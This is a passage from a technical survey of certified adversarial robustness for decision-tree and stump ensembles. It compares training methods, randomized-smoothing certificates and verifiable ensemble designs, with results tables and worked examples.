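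Guo and colleagues tested both algorithms on 18 datasets with between 351 and 15,170 points. They ran 5-fold cross-validation five times, giving 25 results per method and dataset. They scaled features to between −1 and 1, so their radii are not directly comparable with those in the earlier tables.

| Method | Single tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| FPRDT and PRAdaBoost | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Andriushchenko and Hein | 75.0 | did not finish on three datasets |
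| ROCT | 73.4 | not tested |
| GROOT | 72.3 | 74.9 |

The table gives the average robust accuracy in percent. An ensemble of 100 boosted trees was only 1.2 points better on average than a single FPRDT tree. Boosting helped more on some datasets, such as MNIST 2 vs 6, where robust accuracy rose from 89.5% to 94.4%. For many of these tasks, though, a single tree would be nearly as robust and far easier to verify.

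The paper reports nine wins, seven ties and two losses for PRAdaBoost against Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees. Three of the wins are evidently on the pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, where Andriushchenko and Hein's code had not finished after 12 hours. On the 15 datasets where both methods finished, PRAdaBoost therefore has six wins, seven ties and two losses, and its average robust accuracy is 81.3%, compared with 80.3% for Andriushchenko and Hein's trees. This small advantage is uncertain, because the 25 results come from overlapping training sets, which can make a standard t-test overstate the significance of differences.

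PRAdaBoost could also grow trees of any depth, while the older method was limited to a depth of 8 according to the main text, or 4 according to the list of settings. PRAdaBoost's clearer advantage is that it was about ten times as fast.

The comparison is less informative about TREANT and ROCT. Both had a depth limit of 4, ROCT had a time limit of 30 minutes per tree, and TREANT finished on only five datasets. Of FPRDT's 16 reported wins over TREANT, 13 are on datasets where TREANT returned no result.

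### Training time and robustness

The table compares what each method minimises and how the time for one split on one feature grows with the number of training points $n$. For ROCT, the time is for the whole tree.

| Method | Training objective | Guarantee in training | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREANT | worst-case loss of one tree | covers every attack the rules allow | $n^2$, and more with many rules |
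| Cost-aware trees | worst split score found by greedy search | none | up to $n^2$ |
| GROOT | worst-case Gini impurity | none | $n\log n$ |
| ROCT | robust error of one tree | optimal if the solver finishes | exponential |
| FPRDT | robust error of one tree | exact count, falls with every split | $n\log n$ |
| PRAdaBoost | bound on the ensemble's exponential loss | upper bound | $n\log n$ |
| Robust boosting, 2019 | bound on the ensemble's exponential loss | upper bound | $n^2$ |

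Guo and colleagues argue that the fast search requires 0/1 loss, because other losses would require revisiting all the points at each threshold. The tree-wise bound with exponential loss does not seem to require this repeated pass. Once the sign of the step is fixed, the best outputs depend only on four sums of weights, and moving the threshold past one point changes these sums by that point's weight. An algorithm could therefore keep running totals, as FPRDT does, and reduce the search time from $n^2$ to $n\log n$.

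In their 2025 comparison, Gerlach and colleagues state that robust boosting takes longer than standard boosting by a factor of $\log T\log n$, for $T$ trees and $n$ training points. This factor is too small to match the original algorithm's running time, which grows as $n^2$. Their measurements fit the quadratic figure better. For the largest training sets, with about 6,400 points, $\log T\log n$ is about 40 with 100 trees, while $n^2$ is about 730 times $n\log n$. On these datasets, robust boosting took between 240 and 1,300 times as long as ordinary boosted trees, though differences between the implementations may account for part of the gap.

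Each method had up to 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and verification. The researchers tuned the training radius along with the other settings, aiming for high accuracy both with and without an attack. The next table gives the median robust accuracy and the training time of the final model. The robust boosting column shows results for stumps trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's method.

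| Dataset | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Robust boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 86%, 0.08 s | 86%, 0.4 s | 83%, 11 s |
| Ionosphere | 83%, 0.15 s | 92%, 0.5 s | 90%, 36 s |
| German credit | 70%, 0.04 s | 69%, 0.6 s | 72%, 15 s |
| Adult | 84%, 0.27 s | 84%, 0.6 s | 85%, 287 s |
| Microsoft malware | 41%, 0.62 s | 58%, 3.2 s | 60%, 442 s |
| Card fraud | 10%, 0.32 s | 76%, 2.5 s | 78%, 2,823 s |

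Robust boosting had the highest robust accuracy of all eight methods on German credit, malware and fraud, and tied for the highest on Adult. Its lead over GROOT forests was at most three points, and training took between 27 and 1,100 times as long. Verification offset some of this difference, because verifying boosted stumps took about a tenth as long as training them, while verifying GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times as long as training them. In most cases the forests still took less time in total.

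The attacks varied widely in strength. They were meant to fool the ordinary forest on 10% of the points it classified correctly, but they could fool it on 87% for card fraud and 1% for Adult, so we can learn little about robustness from Adult. On malware, fraud and Adult, robust boosting was equally accurate with and without an attack. This could be because its thresholds were well placed, or because it predicted the larger class more often, which Gerlach and colleagues describe as an easy way to gain robustness.

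## 2022: certificates from exact averaging over noise

Most methods above train against l-infinity changes or a list of allowed edits. For l1 and l2, a verifier still had to account for how an attacker might divide the budget among features, which Wang and colleagues could do only approximately. Horváth and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the classifier. Their method, DRS (de-randomized smoothing), adds random noise to the input, calculates exactly how a stump ensemble responds to it, and derives a certificate from the result.

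### From a noisy vote to a radius

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier from any base classifier. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that the base classifier outputs most often when random noise is added to the input. Let $p$ be the probability that the base classifier outputs the correct class under this noise. If $p$ is above one half, the smoothed classifier is correct, and no change to the input smaller than the certified radius can alter its prediction.

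| Norm | Noise on each feature | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | uniform between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ | $2\lambda\,(p-\tfrac12)$ |
| l2 | Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ | $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ |

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, a probability of 0.841 gives an l2 radius of one standard deviation.

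Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) proved the l1 formula in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. Uniform noise spreads the input evenly over a cube with sides of length $2\lambda$. When an attacker moves the input by $\delta$, the cube moves too, and at most a fraction $\|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)$ of the old cube lies outside the new one. In the worst case, the base classifier is correct on everything the cube loses and wrong on everything it gains, so the probability of a correct prediction falls from $p$ to no less than $p - \|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)$. This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_1$ is below $2\lambda(p-\frac12)$.

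For Gaussian noise, the worst base classifier with a given $p$ has a flat decision boundary at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the input, so the attacker must move the input that far to bring $p$ down to one half. In both norms the attacker still has a single budget to divide among all the features, but the formulas hold for every way of dividing it, so the verifier needs only $p$.

For most models nobody can compute $p$ exactly. The usual approach is to run the base classifier on about 100,000 noisy copies of each input and calculate a lower confidence limit for $p$, with a risk, typically one in 1,000, that the true $p$ is lower. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time this takes the main weakness of randomized smoothing. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the classifier labels all 100,000 copies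 correctly, the confidence limit is only 0.99993, so the l2 radius cannot exceed 3.8 standard deviations of the noise.

### The exact calculation for stumps

As in the l-infinity certificate, DRS groups the stumps by feature. It adds independent noise to each feature, so the outputs of different groups are independent. This holds even though the attacker has to share a budget across features, because the independence comes from the noise and no longer depends on the norm as it did for l-infinity.

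Between thresholds, the total output of the stumps on feature $k$ is constant. The probability of each possible output $v$ is therefore the probability $\pi_k(v)$ that the noisy feature lands in the matching intervals. Let $P_k(t)$ be the probability that the stumps on the first $k$ features add up to $t$. Dynamic programming then brings in one feature at a time:

$$P_k(t) = \sum_{v} \pi_k(v)\,P_{k-1}(t-v).$$

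In the three-stump example, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 crosses the thresholds with probabilities 0.309, 0.227 and 0.171. The table shows the probability of each possible sum.

| Stumps included | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | 0.309 | | 0.691 | | |
| 1 and 2 | | 0.070 | | 0.395 | | 0.535 | |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.012 | | 0.126 | | 0.419 | | 0.443 |

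The sum is positive with probability 0.862, so the certified l2 radius is $0.2\,\Phi^{-1}(0.862)$, or about 0.218.

Moving the input to (0.60, 0.65, 0.50), an l2 change of 0.180, makes the base ensemble misclassify it. The certificate still holds because it applies to the smoothed model, which is a different classifier. At that point, noise flips each of the first two stumps half the time and the third 17% of the time. Under this noise, the base ensemble gives the correct answer with probability 0.664, so the smoothed model still predicts +1.

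The certificate is sound but incomplete. The smallest l2 change that fools the smoothed model is about 0.254 (0.147 per feature). The radius formula gives a smaller value because it must hold for any base classifier with the same $p$, including ones that no stump ensemble could represent. Lee and colleagues measured a similar gap on a single decision tree with binary features, where they could compute both $p$ and the exact worst case. After one feature changed, the general bound on the prediction probability differed from the exact value by 0.36 on average.

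Smoothing does not always increase the radius, either. With uniform noise and $\lambda=0.2$, the three-stump model has $p = 0.961$ and a certified l1 radius of 0.184. No choice of $\lambda$ raises the certified radius above 0.22, although the original ensemble's prediction stays the same under every l1 change below 0.25.

The number of possible sums can grow exponentially with the number of features, so DRS rounds every stump output to one of about 100 levels. Unlike Wang and colleagues, who rounded the attacker's moves, DRS rounds the model. The rounded ensemble makes the predictions, so $p$ is exact for the model in use. With only three or five levels, the MNIST 1 vs 5 ensemble predicted the same digit for every image, but results changed little beyond 50 levels.

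Horváth and colleagues compared exact calculation with sampling on the same MNIST 1 vs 5 stumps, with $\sigma=0.5$. At an l2 radius of 2.0, the exact method certified 65.3% of the test images and sampling certified none, because 100,000 samples are too few to certify a radius above 1.9. The exact calculation took less than a millisecond per image. For the l1 norm, the two methods gave almost the same radii, because the l1 formula is much less sensitive to small differences in $p$ near 1.

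### Training under noise

A base ensemble has to perform well on noisy inputs, so DRS also accounts for the noise in training. For every training point and candidate threshold, it computes the probability that the noisy feature falls below the threshold. The point counts toward the left side with that probability as its weight, and toward the right side with the remainder. A leaf outputs the share of its weight that comes from +1 points, and the ensemble predicts +1 if the average output is above 0.5. DRS chooses the threshold that leaves the least uncertainty about the label, measured by entropy. Horváth and colleagues prove that this threshold and these leaf outputs together maximise the likelihood of the labels under noise. The effect is the same as training on infinitely many noisy copies of the data.

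On the breast-cancer dataset with $\sigma=1$, this method certified 86.1% of test points at an l2 radius of 0.5. Training on randomly drawn noisy copies gave 75.2%. Training on clean data gave 25.5%, because the resulting ensemble predicted the same class for nearly every point once noise was added.

The likelihood does not depend on the radius that the model must withstand. In the earlier four-point dataset, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 makes 0.5 the best threshold, with outputs of 0.21 and 0.79. Smoothing a single stump does not move its decision boundary, so at a radius of 0.1 the model is robust only on the two outer points, while the stump trained on the worst case is robust on three points.

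Two boosting methods therefore train for a chosen radius. The first, RobTreeBoost, computes an unfavourable percentile of the ensemble's output for every training point and fits the next stump to the difference between that percentile and the label. To certify the three-stump point at a radius of 0.25, $p$ must be at least $\Phi(1.25)=0.894$, so the sum must be positive at the 10.6th percentile. It is −1 there, because the sum is negative with probability 0.138. In their experiments, Horváth and colleagues treated the percentile as a setting to tune. For breast-cancer in l1, they trained for a $p$ of 0.60, although a radius of 1.0 requires 0.75 at their noise level.

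In each round, RobAdaBoost trains and smooths a whole stump ensemble. Like AdaBoost, it then reweights the training points, increasing the weights of those that the new ensemble does not certify at the target radius. The final model is a weighted vote of 20 smoothed ensembles. To certify a point, the method sorts the ensembles by their certified radii and takes the largest radius at which ensembles with more than half of the votes are certified. Like the tree-wise bound of Andriushchenko and Hein, this makes the pessimistic assumption that the attacker can use the full budget against every ensemble at once.

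### Results in l1 and l2

The table compares DRS with the stumps that Wang and colleagues trained for each norm. It gives ordinary accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in percent. The boosted models use RobTreeBoost on the two tabular datasets and RobAdaBoost on the images.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Wang and colleagues | DRS with boosting | DRS without boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | l1, 1.0 | 98.5 / 64.2 | 100 / 83.9 | 100 / 81.0 |
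| diabetes | l1, 0.05 | 72.7 / 68.2 | 77.9 / 72.1 | 76.0 / 69.5 |
| Sandals vs sneakers | l1, 0.5 | 87.6 / 67.8 | 87.2 / 84.2 | 85.8 / 83.3 |
| MNIST 1 vs 5 | l1, 1.0 | 95.5 / 83.8 | 99.3 / 98.1 | 96.6 / 94.1 |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | l1, 1.0 | 92.3 / 66.5 | 96.6 / 94.1 | 96.3 / 93.9 |
| breast-cancer | l2, 0.7 | 91.2 / 60.6 | 100 / 82.5 | 100 / 75.2 |
| Sandals vs sneakers | l2, 0.4 | 75.5 / 51.5 | 91.0 / 84.5 | 86.8 / 81.2 |
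| MNIST 1 vs 5 | l2, 0.8 | 95.6 / 63.4 | 99.2 / 96.3 | 95.8 / 91.6 |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | l2, 0.8 | 86.3 / 23.0 | 96.3 / 89.6 | 96.3 / 89.6 |

DRS had higher robust accuracy in every row. On MNIST 2 vs 6 at an l2 radius of 0.8, robust accuracy rose from 23.0% to 89.6%, and ordinary accuracy rose by ten points. The true gains may be slightly larger, because the figures for Wang and colleagues are exact and those for DRS are lower bounds. The gains on the image pairs are far too large to be due to chance.

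The source of the gains is less clear. Wang and colleagues used 20 to 40 stumps, whereas DRS trains one per useful feature, or more than 500 on MNIST 2 vs 6. Spreading the decision over hundreds of pixels makes it harder to change under a small l1 or l2 budget, regardless of the certification method. The experiments do not test Wang and colleagues' method with equally large ensembles.

The tabular results are weaker evidence. On diabetes, the gain from 68.2% to 72.1% is six of 154 test points. On breast-cancer, the collapsed clean-trained ensemble's result implies that about 74% of the test points belong to one class, so always predicting that class would give about 74% robust accuracy at any radius. DRS without boosting is barely better than this baseline in l2, and the boosted models are better by eight or nine points. Over five different splits, the unboosted l1 result averaged 72.8% instead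 of 81.0%, probably because the larger class makes up only 65% of the whole dataset.

These certificates are weak against l-infinity changes. On images with 784 pixels, an l2 radius of 0.8 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.8/28, or 0.029. For uniform noise with $\lambda=4$, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an l-infinity radius of at most 0.007, even if $p=1$. The methods that train on the worst case in l-infinity reached 0.3 on the same images.

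### Thresholds outside the data

With uniform noise, a larger $\lambda$ allows certification at much larger radii with little loss of accuracy, up to a point. On MNIST 1 vs 5, stumps trained with $\lambda=8$ had an ordinary accuracy of 97.0% and certified 87% of the images at an l1 radius of 4.0, which is enough to turn four black pixels white. With $\lambda=16$, ordinary accuracy dropped to 90.4%. Increasing Gaussian noise did not have the same benefit, and on MNIST 2 vs 6, raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1.0 reduced certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.0 from 86.3% to 79.2%.

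Horváth and colleagues found that strong uniform noise leads to thresholds outside the range of the data. On MNIST 2 vs 6 with $\lambda=2$, all the thresholds were below −1 or above 1.9, while pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Without noise, all images fall on the same side of each threshold, so the base ensemble predicts the same digit for every image, but the smoothed model is still 96.2% accurate.

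For example, if a stump's threshold is −1, noise between −2 and 2 takes a black pixel (value 0) below the threshold a quarter of the time, but never a white pixel (value 1). The probability falls linearly for values in between. Each stump therefore contributes a small amount that changes linearly with the pixel's brightness, and the smoothed model acts much like a linear classifier with its weight spread over many pixels.

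Anyone who relies on the certificate must therefore use the smoothed model for predictions. This takes little computing time here, but it makes the model harder to interpret, because a threshold that no real input crosses is not a readable rule.

### Categorical features

Tables often contain categorical features, such as occupation, that cannot take Gaussian noise. DRS leaves these features free of noise and gives each one an output per category. The attacker may change up to $r_0$ categorical features and also move the numerical features by a limited l1 or l2 distance. The verifier computes the most damage that changing each categorical feature can do and adds up the $r_0$ largest values, as in the l0 certificate for stumps. It then shifts the whole output distribution by this sum and computes $p$ and the radius from the shifted distribution.

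In the three-stump example, suppose the third feature is categorical and changing it can flip its stump. If the attacker does not change the category, the model is correct unless noise flips both of the other stumps, so $p = 0.930$ and the l2 radius for the numerical features is 0.295. If the attacker changes the category, the model is correct only when noise flips neither stump, so $p = 0.535$ and the radius falls to 0.017.

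Horváth and colleagues tested this by predicting whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 (the Adult dataset) and whether a borrower is a high default risk (the Credit dataset). They scaled the numerical features to a standard deviation of 1. The table gives balanced certified accuracy, the average over the two classes, in percent. Always predicting one class would give 50% at any radius.

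| Dataset | Categorical features changed | l2 radius 0 | l2 radius 0.5 | l2 radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | model does not use them | 74.9 | 42.4 | 14.5 |
| Adult | 0 | 77.5 | 68.1 | 48.7 |
| Adult | 1 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 34.3 |
| Adult | 2 | 51.4 | 37.5 | 21.5 |
| Credit | model does not use them | 56.1 | 33.3 | 9.7 |
| Credit | 0 | 74.1 | 67.3 | 57.1 |
| Credit | 1 | 52.7 | 41.7 | 37.1 |
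| Credit | 2 | 29.3 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

Categorical features made the models much more robust to numerical changes when the attacker could not change the categories. But changing one category reduced the Credit model to 52.7%, hardly better than a constant prediction, and changing two did the same to the Adult model. The joint certificate is sound, but these models are useful only against weak attackers. Their plain accuracy is also low, with 70.0% in cross-validation on Adult, where always predicting the larger class would give about 75%.

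Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, extend joint certificates to any model by also adding noise to the discrete features, for example by randomly replacing some values. They prove that certifying the two kinds of feature separately and combining the results is not valid in general. DRS avoids this problem because it computes the numerical radius after the worst categorical change. For a linear classifier on Adult, the newer method certified more than 30% of the points at an l2 radius of 1.9 when the categories were fixed, but none beyond 0.75 when the attacker could change two. The method has to estimate $p$ by sampling, and it is unclear how much this loses on stump ensembles because Delattre and colleagues did not test them.

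### Deeper trees and other models

DRS also works for a single tree, and for ensembles in which no two trees use the same feature. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities that each noisy feature value falls within the leaf's range for that feature. Dynamic programming then runs over the trees instead of the features. Calzavara and colleagues later used a related restriction to verify boosted trees without adding noise.

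The method fails when trees share features, because the same noise then affects several trees. In the earlier two-tree example, no input makes both trees output −1, but multiplying their individual probabilities of −1 would give this outcome a positive probability.

Horváth and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because trees did worse than stumps in Wang and colleagues' tests. The DRS results weaken that argument. Stumps became far more robust on MNIST 2 vs 6 with new training and certification methods, so trees' poor results with the older methods do not show that trees are unsuitable.

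Sampling remains an option for ensembles whose trees share features, since it works with any classifier. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies it to language models that read descriptions of network traffic, adding noise only to the features that an attacker controls. As with stumps, training under noise was essential. Training with noise instead of on clean data raised the share of test points certified on two datasets from between 14% and 57% to between 68% and 100%. The choice of features mattered less, since adding noise to a random set did about as well on average as adding it to the attacker's features.

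Each prediction requires running a language model, so Li uses only 200 samples per input. With that many samples and $\sigma=0.25$, the radius cannot exceed 0.456, even if all the samples agree. The median certified radii start at about 0.45, which suggests that at the lowest noise level the number of samples, rather than the model, limited most of the certificates.

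## 2020 to 2026: ensembles built so that their trees can be checked separately

Smoothing makes certification easier by adding noise to the classifier's input. Another approach uses ordinary trees but restricts the features or thresholds they may share, so that a verifier can check each tree separately and combine the results. This avoids the long verification times that are the main difficulty with unrestricted ensembles. Gerlach and colleagues found that the time to solve the MILP grows exponentially with model size, and that random forests took roughly ten times as long to verify as boosted trees.

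### Giving each tree its own features

In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) defend against an l0 attacker who can change up to $b$ features. They divide the features at random into $2b+1$ groups of nearly equal size and train one tree on each group. Each feature belongs to one group, so the attacker can affect at most $b$ trees, and at least $b+1$ keep their votes. The three-stump example has this structure with $b=1$, since changing one feature flips only one of the three stumps.

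They call such a forest robust because the attacker cannot affect most of its trees. But this does not make every prediction robust, because some of the trees the attacker cannot affect may already be wrong. If one of the $2b+1$ trees misclassifies a point, the attacker may win the vote by flipping $b$ others.

The method therefore repeats the random division $r$ times and combines all $r(2b+1)$ trees. The attacker can affect at most $rb$ of them, so the prediction is safe if fewer than $r/2$ trees misclassify the unaltered point. For example, with $b=1$ and $r=33$, the forest has 99 trees, and the prediction is safe if at most 16 of them misclassify the unaltered point.

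A more precise certificate uses the path each point takes through the trees. For every feature, the verifier counts the correct trees that test it on that path. It keeps separate counts for tests that an increase could change and tests that a decrease could change, because the attacker can't do both. The fast version adds the $b$ largest counts, using one direction per feature. The slower version tries every set of $b$ features and counts each tree only once. Both assume every counted tree will give the wrong answer, so they never certify a vulnerable point.

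On the breast-cancer dataset, a forest trained with $b=2$ classified 87.0% of the test points correctly under the worst change to two features. The slower certificate proved an accuracy of at least 83.5%, and the fast one at least 82.0%. A forest trained with $b=1$ classified 67.0% correctly under the same attack, but neither certificate could prove this for any of the points, because changing two features can affect two trees in every group of three.

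The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, when an attacker changes zero, one or two features. The random subspace method trains each tree on a random 20% of the features, so the trees' feature sets can overlap.

| Dataset | Larger class | Random forest | Random subspaces | Disjoint groups, $b=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 60.6 | 96 / 58 / 18 | 90 / 82 / 70 | 86 / 83 / 77 |
| Wine | 73.0 | 98 / 87 / 15 | 97 / 92 / 71 | 95 / 92 / 79 |
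| breast-cancer | 62.7 | 96 / 91 / 80 | 96 / 92 / 87 | 95 / 93 / 90 |

Most of the improvement over random forests comes from restricting each tree to a few features, which random subspaces also do. Making the feature groups disjoint adds three to eight points when an attacker changes two features. The wine result is weak evidence because the test set has only about 59 examples. Calzavara and colleagues write that their method outperforms state-of-the-art adversarial learning, but their experiments include no method that trains against attacks.

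A large $b$ requires many informative features. With $b=5$, the method divides them among 11 trees, and accuracy on the spam data without an attack is 86%, compared with 93% at $b=1$.

### Keeping thresholds apart

Disjoint groups are stricter than necessary if the attacker can move each feature only a little. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, let trees share a feature as long as their thresholds on it are far apart. An ensemble is large-spread if any two thresholds $v$ and $v'$ on the same feature in different trees satisfy

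$$|v-v'| > 2\epsilon.$$

An attacker can cross a threshold only if it lies within $\epsilon$ of the point's value for that feature. Two such thresholds are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, which the condition rules out for thresholds in different trees. Changing a feature can therefore affect at most one tree. The argument works for every lp norm with $p>0$, because under each of them a single feature can move by at most $\epsilon$. Under l0 a feature can move any distance, so different trees must not share features, as in feature partitioning.

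Without this spacing, combining separate checks can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a feature has the value 0.50 and the l1 radius is 0.1:

- If two trees have thresholds at 0.45 and 0.55, the attacker must lower the feature to flip one and raise it to flip the other. Each tree is vulnerable, but no attack flips both, so separate checks are too pessimistic.
- If the thresholds are at 0.55 and 0.57, a single move of 0.07 flips both trees. Adding the separate distances gives 0.12, which is over the budget, so a verifier could certify a vulnerable point.

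### Checking a majority vote

In the 2023 method, every tree has one vote and the number of trees $m$ is odd. For each tree, the verifier uses the same box distances as in the single-tree check to find the distance from the point to the nearest leaf with the wrong label. A tree that is already wrong has distance zero. The verifier then combines the $(m+1)/2$ smallest distances, since the attacker needs that many votes. For l0 and l1 it adds them, for l2 it takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and for l-infinity it takes the largest. The point is robust exactly when the result is greater than $\epsilon$.

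The three-stump model satisfies the spacing condition at any radius because each stump tests a different feature. The attacker needs two votes. Combining the two smallest distances, 0.10 and 0.15, gives the same smallest evasion in each norm as the mixed-integer program does.

Sorting is enough because all votes count equally, so the attacker always does best by flipping the votes that require the smallest perturbations. For an ensemble with $N$ nodes, the check takes $O(N+m\log m)$ time.

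Training such an ensemble is harder than checking it. Calzavara and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a forest contains a large-spread subset of a given size. In their experiments, even two trees from an ordinary random forest violated the large-spread condition, because the trees split on the same important features at similar thresholds.

Their algorithm therefore trains more trees than it needs and adds them one at a time, starting with those that conflict on the fewest features. When two thresholds are too close, it pushes them apart by a random amount. It repeats this until no conflicts remain, or discards the tree if that takes too many rounds. The algorithm doesn't refit the leaves after moving a threshold, so the tree may fit the data less well. For larger ensembles, it can also divide the features into groups and build a smaller ensemble on each.

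The next table compares forests of 101 trees at the largest l-infinity radius tested on each dataset. Some values for ordinary forests are ranges because the verifier timed out on some points.

| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy, ordinary → large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary → large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts vs dresses | 0.015 | 96% → 92% | 50–52% → 89% |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | 0.015 | 99% → 99% | 62–72% → 94% |
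| REWEMA (malware) | 0.015 | 98% → 88% | 78% → 88% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94% → 85% | 81% → 82% |

The restriction did not measurably reduce accuracy on MNIST, but on Webspam it lowered accuracy by nine points and raised robustness by one. The large-spread malware detector relied more on categorical and ordinal features and less on a few numerical ones that the ordinary forest used. Small changes rarely cross thresholds on categorical and ordinal features, which helps explain why the detector was more robust but less accurate.

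Checking all 4,200 MNIST test images took 129 seconds. With a limit of one minute per image, SILVA, a verifier for unrestricted tree ensembles, took about four hours on an ordinary forest of the same size and left 190 images undecided. With ten minutes per image, 166 remained undecided.

These radii are small, however. Andriushchenko and Hein used a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, which is twenty times as large. At that radius, thresholds on the same pixel in different trees would have to be more than 0.6 apart, so at most two trees could use the same pixel. If the thresholds also had to lie between 0.3 and 0.7, where robust training puts almost all of them, only one tree could use each pixel. At a radius of 0.5 or more, trees cannot usefully share any feature scaled between 0 and 1.

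### Boosted trees and the return of the knapsack

In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara and colleagues extend the spacing condition to boosted trees, whose leaves hold real numbers instead of votes. The tree that takes the smallest perturbation to change is then not always the attacker's best target. In one of their examples, a tree outputs 0.2 for a point with label −1. Moving one feature by 1 raises the output to 0.3, while moving another by 5 raises it to 0.8. Calzavara and colleagues describe the attacker as choosing between trees with large scores that are hard to manipulate and trees with small scores that are easy to manipulate.

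The spacing condition still allows the verifier to consider the trees separately. For each leaf within reach, it records the leaf's distance from the input and its gain, which is how far the leaf would move the total towards the wrong class. The attacker chooses at most one leaf per tree to maximize the total gain within the budget.

Under l-infinity, changing the input to attack one tree does not reduce the budget for attacking the others, so the verifier adds up the largest gain from each tree, in time proportional to the number of nodes. The calculation is the same as the tree-wise bound of Andriushchenko and Hein, which the spacing condition makes exact.

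In the other norms, the attacker faces a knapsack problem. Calzavara and colleagues solve it by dynamic programming over the trees. Let $M(i,q)$ be the largest gain from the first $i$ trees with a budget of $q$. If leaf $j$ of tree $i$ has gain $g_{ij}$ and uses $c_{ij}$ of the budget, then

$$M(i,q)=\max\Big\{M(i-1,q),\;\max_{j:\,c_{ij}\le q}\big[M(i-1,q-c_{ij})+g_{ij}\big]\Big\}.$$

The earlier example in which a greedy attack failed shows how this works. The input is 0.12, 0.09 and 0.09 from the thresholds of stumps A, B and C, flipping them lowers the margin by 7, 5 and 5, and the l1 radius is 0.20. Multiplying the distances by 100 gives whole numbers. The table shows the largest reduction in the margin for each of four budgets.

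| Stumps included | 9 | 12 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A and B | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A, B and C | 5 | 7 | 10 | 10 |

The last entry is 10, from flipping B and C. The original margin was 8, so the attack succeeds.

The running time is pseudo-polynomial, so it grows with the numerical size of the budget rather than its number of digits. In l1, each additional decimal place makes the calculation take ten times as long. The verifier can save time by rounding the distances down and the budget up. This remains sound, although it may reject some robust points. For l2, the calculation uses squared distances and a squared budget.

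Training requires only a small change to LightGBM, a widely used library for boosted trees. Once a tree has used a threshold, later trees cannot use any threshold within $2\epsilon$ of it on the same feature. If too few thresholds remain, boosting stops early. Unlike the 2023 method, this method never moves a threshold after fitting, and later trees can compensate for the restrictions on earlier ones.

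The next table gives results at the largest radius tested in each norm. The verifiers for ordinary ensembles were limited to ten seconds per point, so many of their results are ranges.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Accuracy, ordinary → large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary → large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts vs dresses | l-infinity, 0.015 | 97% → 97% | 47–89% → 88% |
| T-shirts vs dresses | l0, 3 features | 97% → 96% | 86% → 85% |
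| T-shirts vs dresses | l1, 0.15 | 97% → 96% | 72% → 66% |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | l-infinity, 0.03 | 99% → 99% | 75–95% → 97% |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | l0, 3 features | 99% → 99% | 23–65% → 96% |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | l1, 0.15 | 99% → 99% | 80–88% → 84% |
| Webspam | l-infinity, 0.0008 | 99% → 99% | 61–97% → 96% |
| Webspam | l0, 3 features | 99% → 96% | unknown → 79% |
| Webspam | l1, 0.004 | 99% → 96% | unknown → 89% |

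The restriction reduced accuracy by at most three percentage points, much less than for the voting forests. On Webspam under l-infinity, the boosted ensemble was 99% accurate at a radius of 0.0008, while the voting forest was only 85% accurate at the smaller radius of 0.0006.

Verification was usually much faster too. For 500 test points of T-shirts vs dresses at the largest l-infinity radius, the new verifier took 4 seconds, compared with 3,448 seconds for SILVA on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. For l0 on Webspam, it took 2 seconds, compared with 902 for the MILP. But SILVA was faster on MNIST at an l-infinity radius of 0.01, taking 1 second compared with 13 for the new verifier. The final version, published in 2025, reports a speedup of up to 100 times.

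### Easy to check or hard to fool

The spacing condition makes a model easy to check, but neither training method minimises the robust loss. Both fit trees to the unaltered training points and restrict only where the thresholds can go. A large-spread ensemble can still have a threshold right next to the data, and the verifier will then quickly find that the nearby points are vulnerable. Calzavara and colleagues describe any gain in robustness as a possible by-product.

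For T-shirts vs dresses under the l1 norm, the large-spread ensemble is easier to check than the ordinary one, but its robust accuracy is six points lower. Calzavara and colleagues attribute such cases to the large-spread models being much smaller than the ordinary ones. They selected the models by ordinary accuracy alone, and suggest also considering robust accuracy, which fast verification makes practical.

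Under l-infinity, training on the robust loss worked far better than the large-spread restriction. On MNIST 2 vs 6, Andriushchenko and Hein's trees reached a robust accuracy of 96% at ten times the radius at which the large-spread ensemble reached 97%. Their trees were also easy to check without the restriction, because the tree-wise bound was almost exact for them. The restriction is therefore easier to justify in l0 and l1, where that bound is looser.

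The two approaches are compatible. Calzavara and colleagues suggest combining them but don't test the combination. Under l-infinity, training large-spread trees on the tree-wise bound would minimise the robust loss itself, because the bound would be exact.

### Certifying that a decision can change

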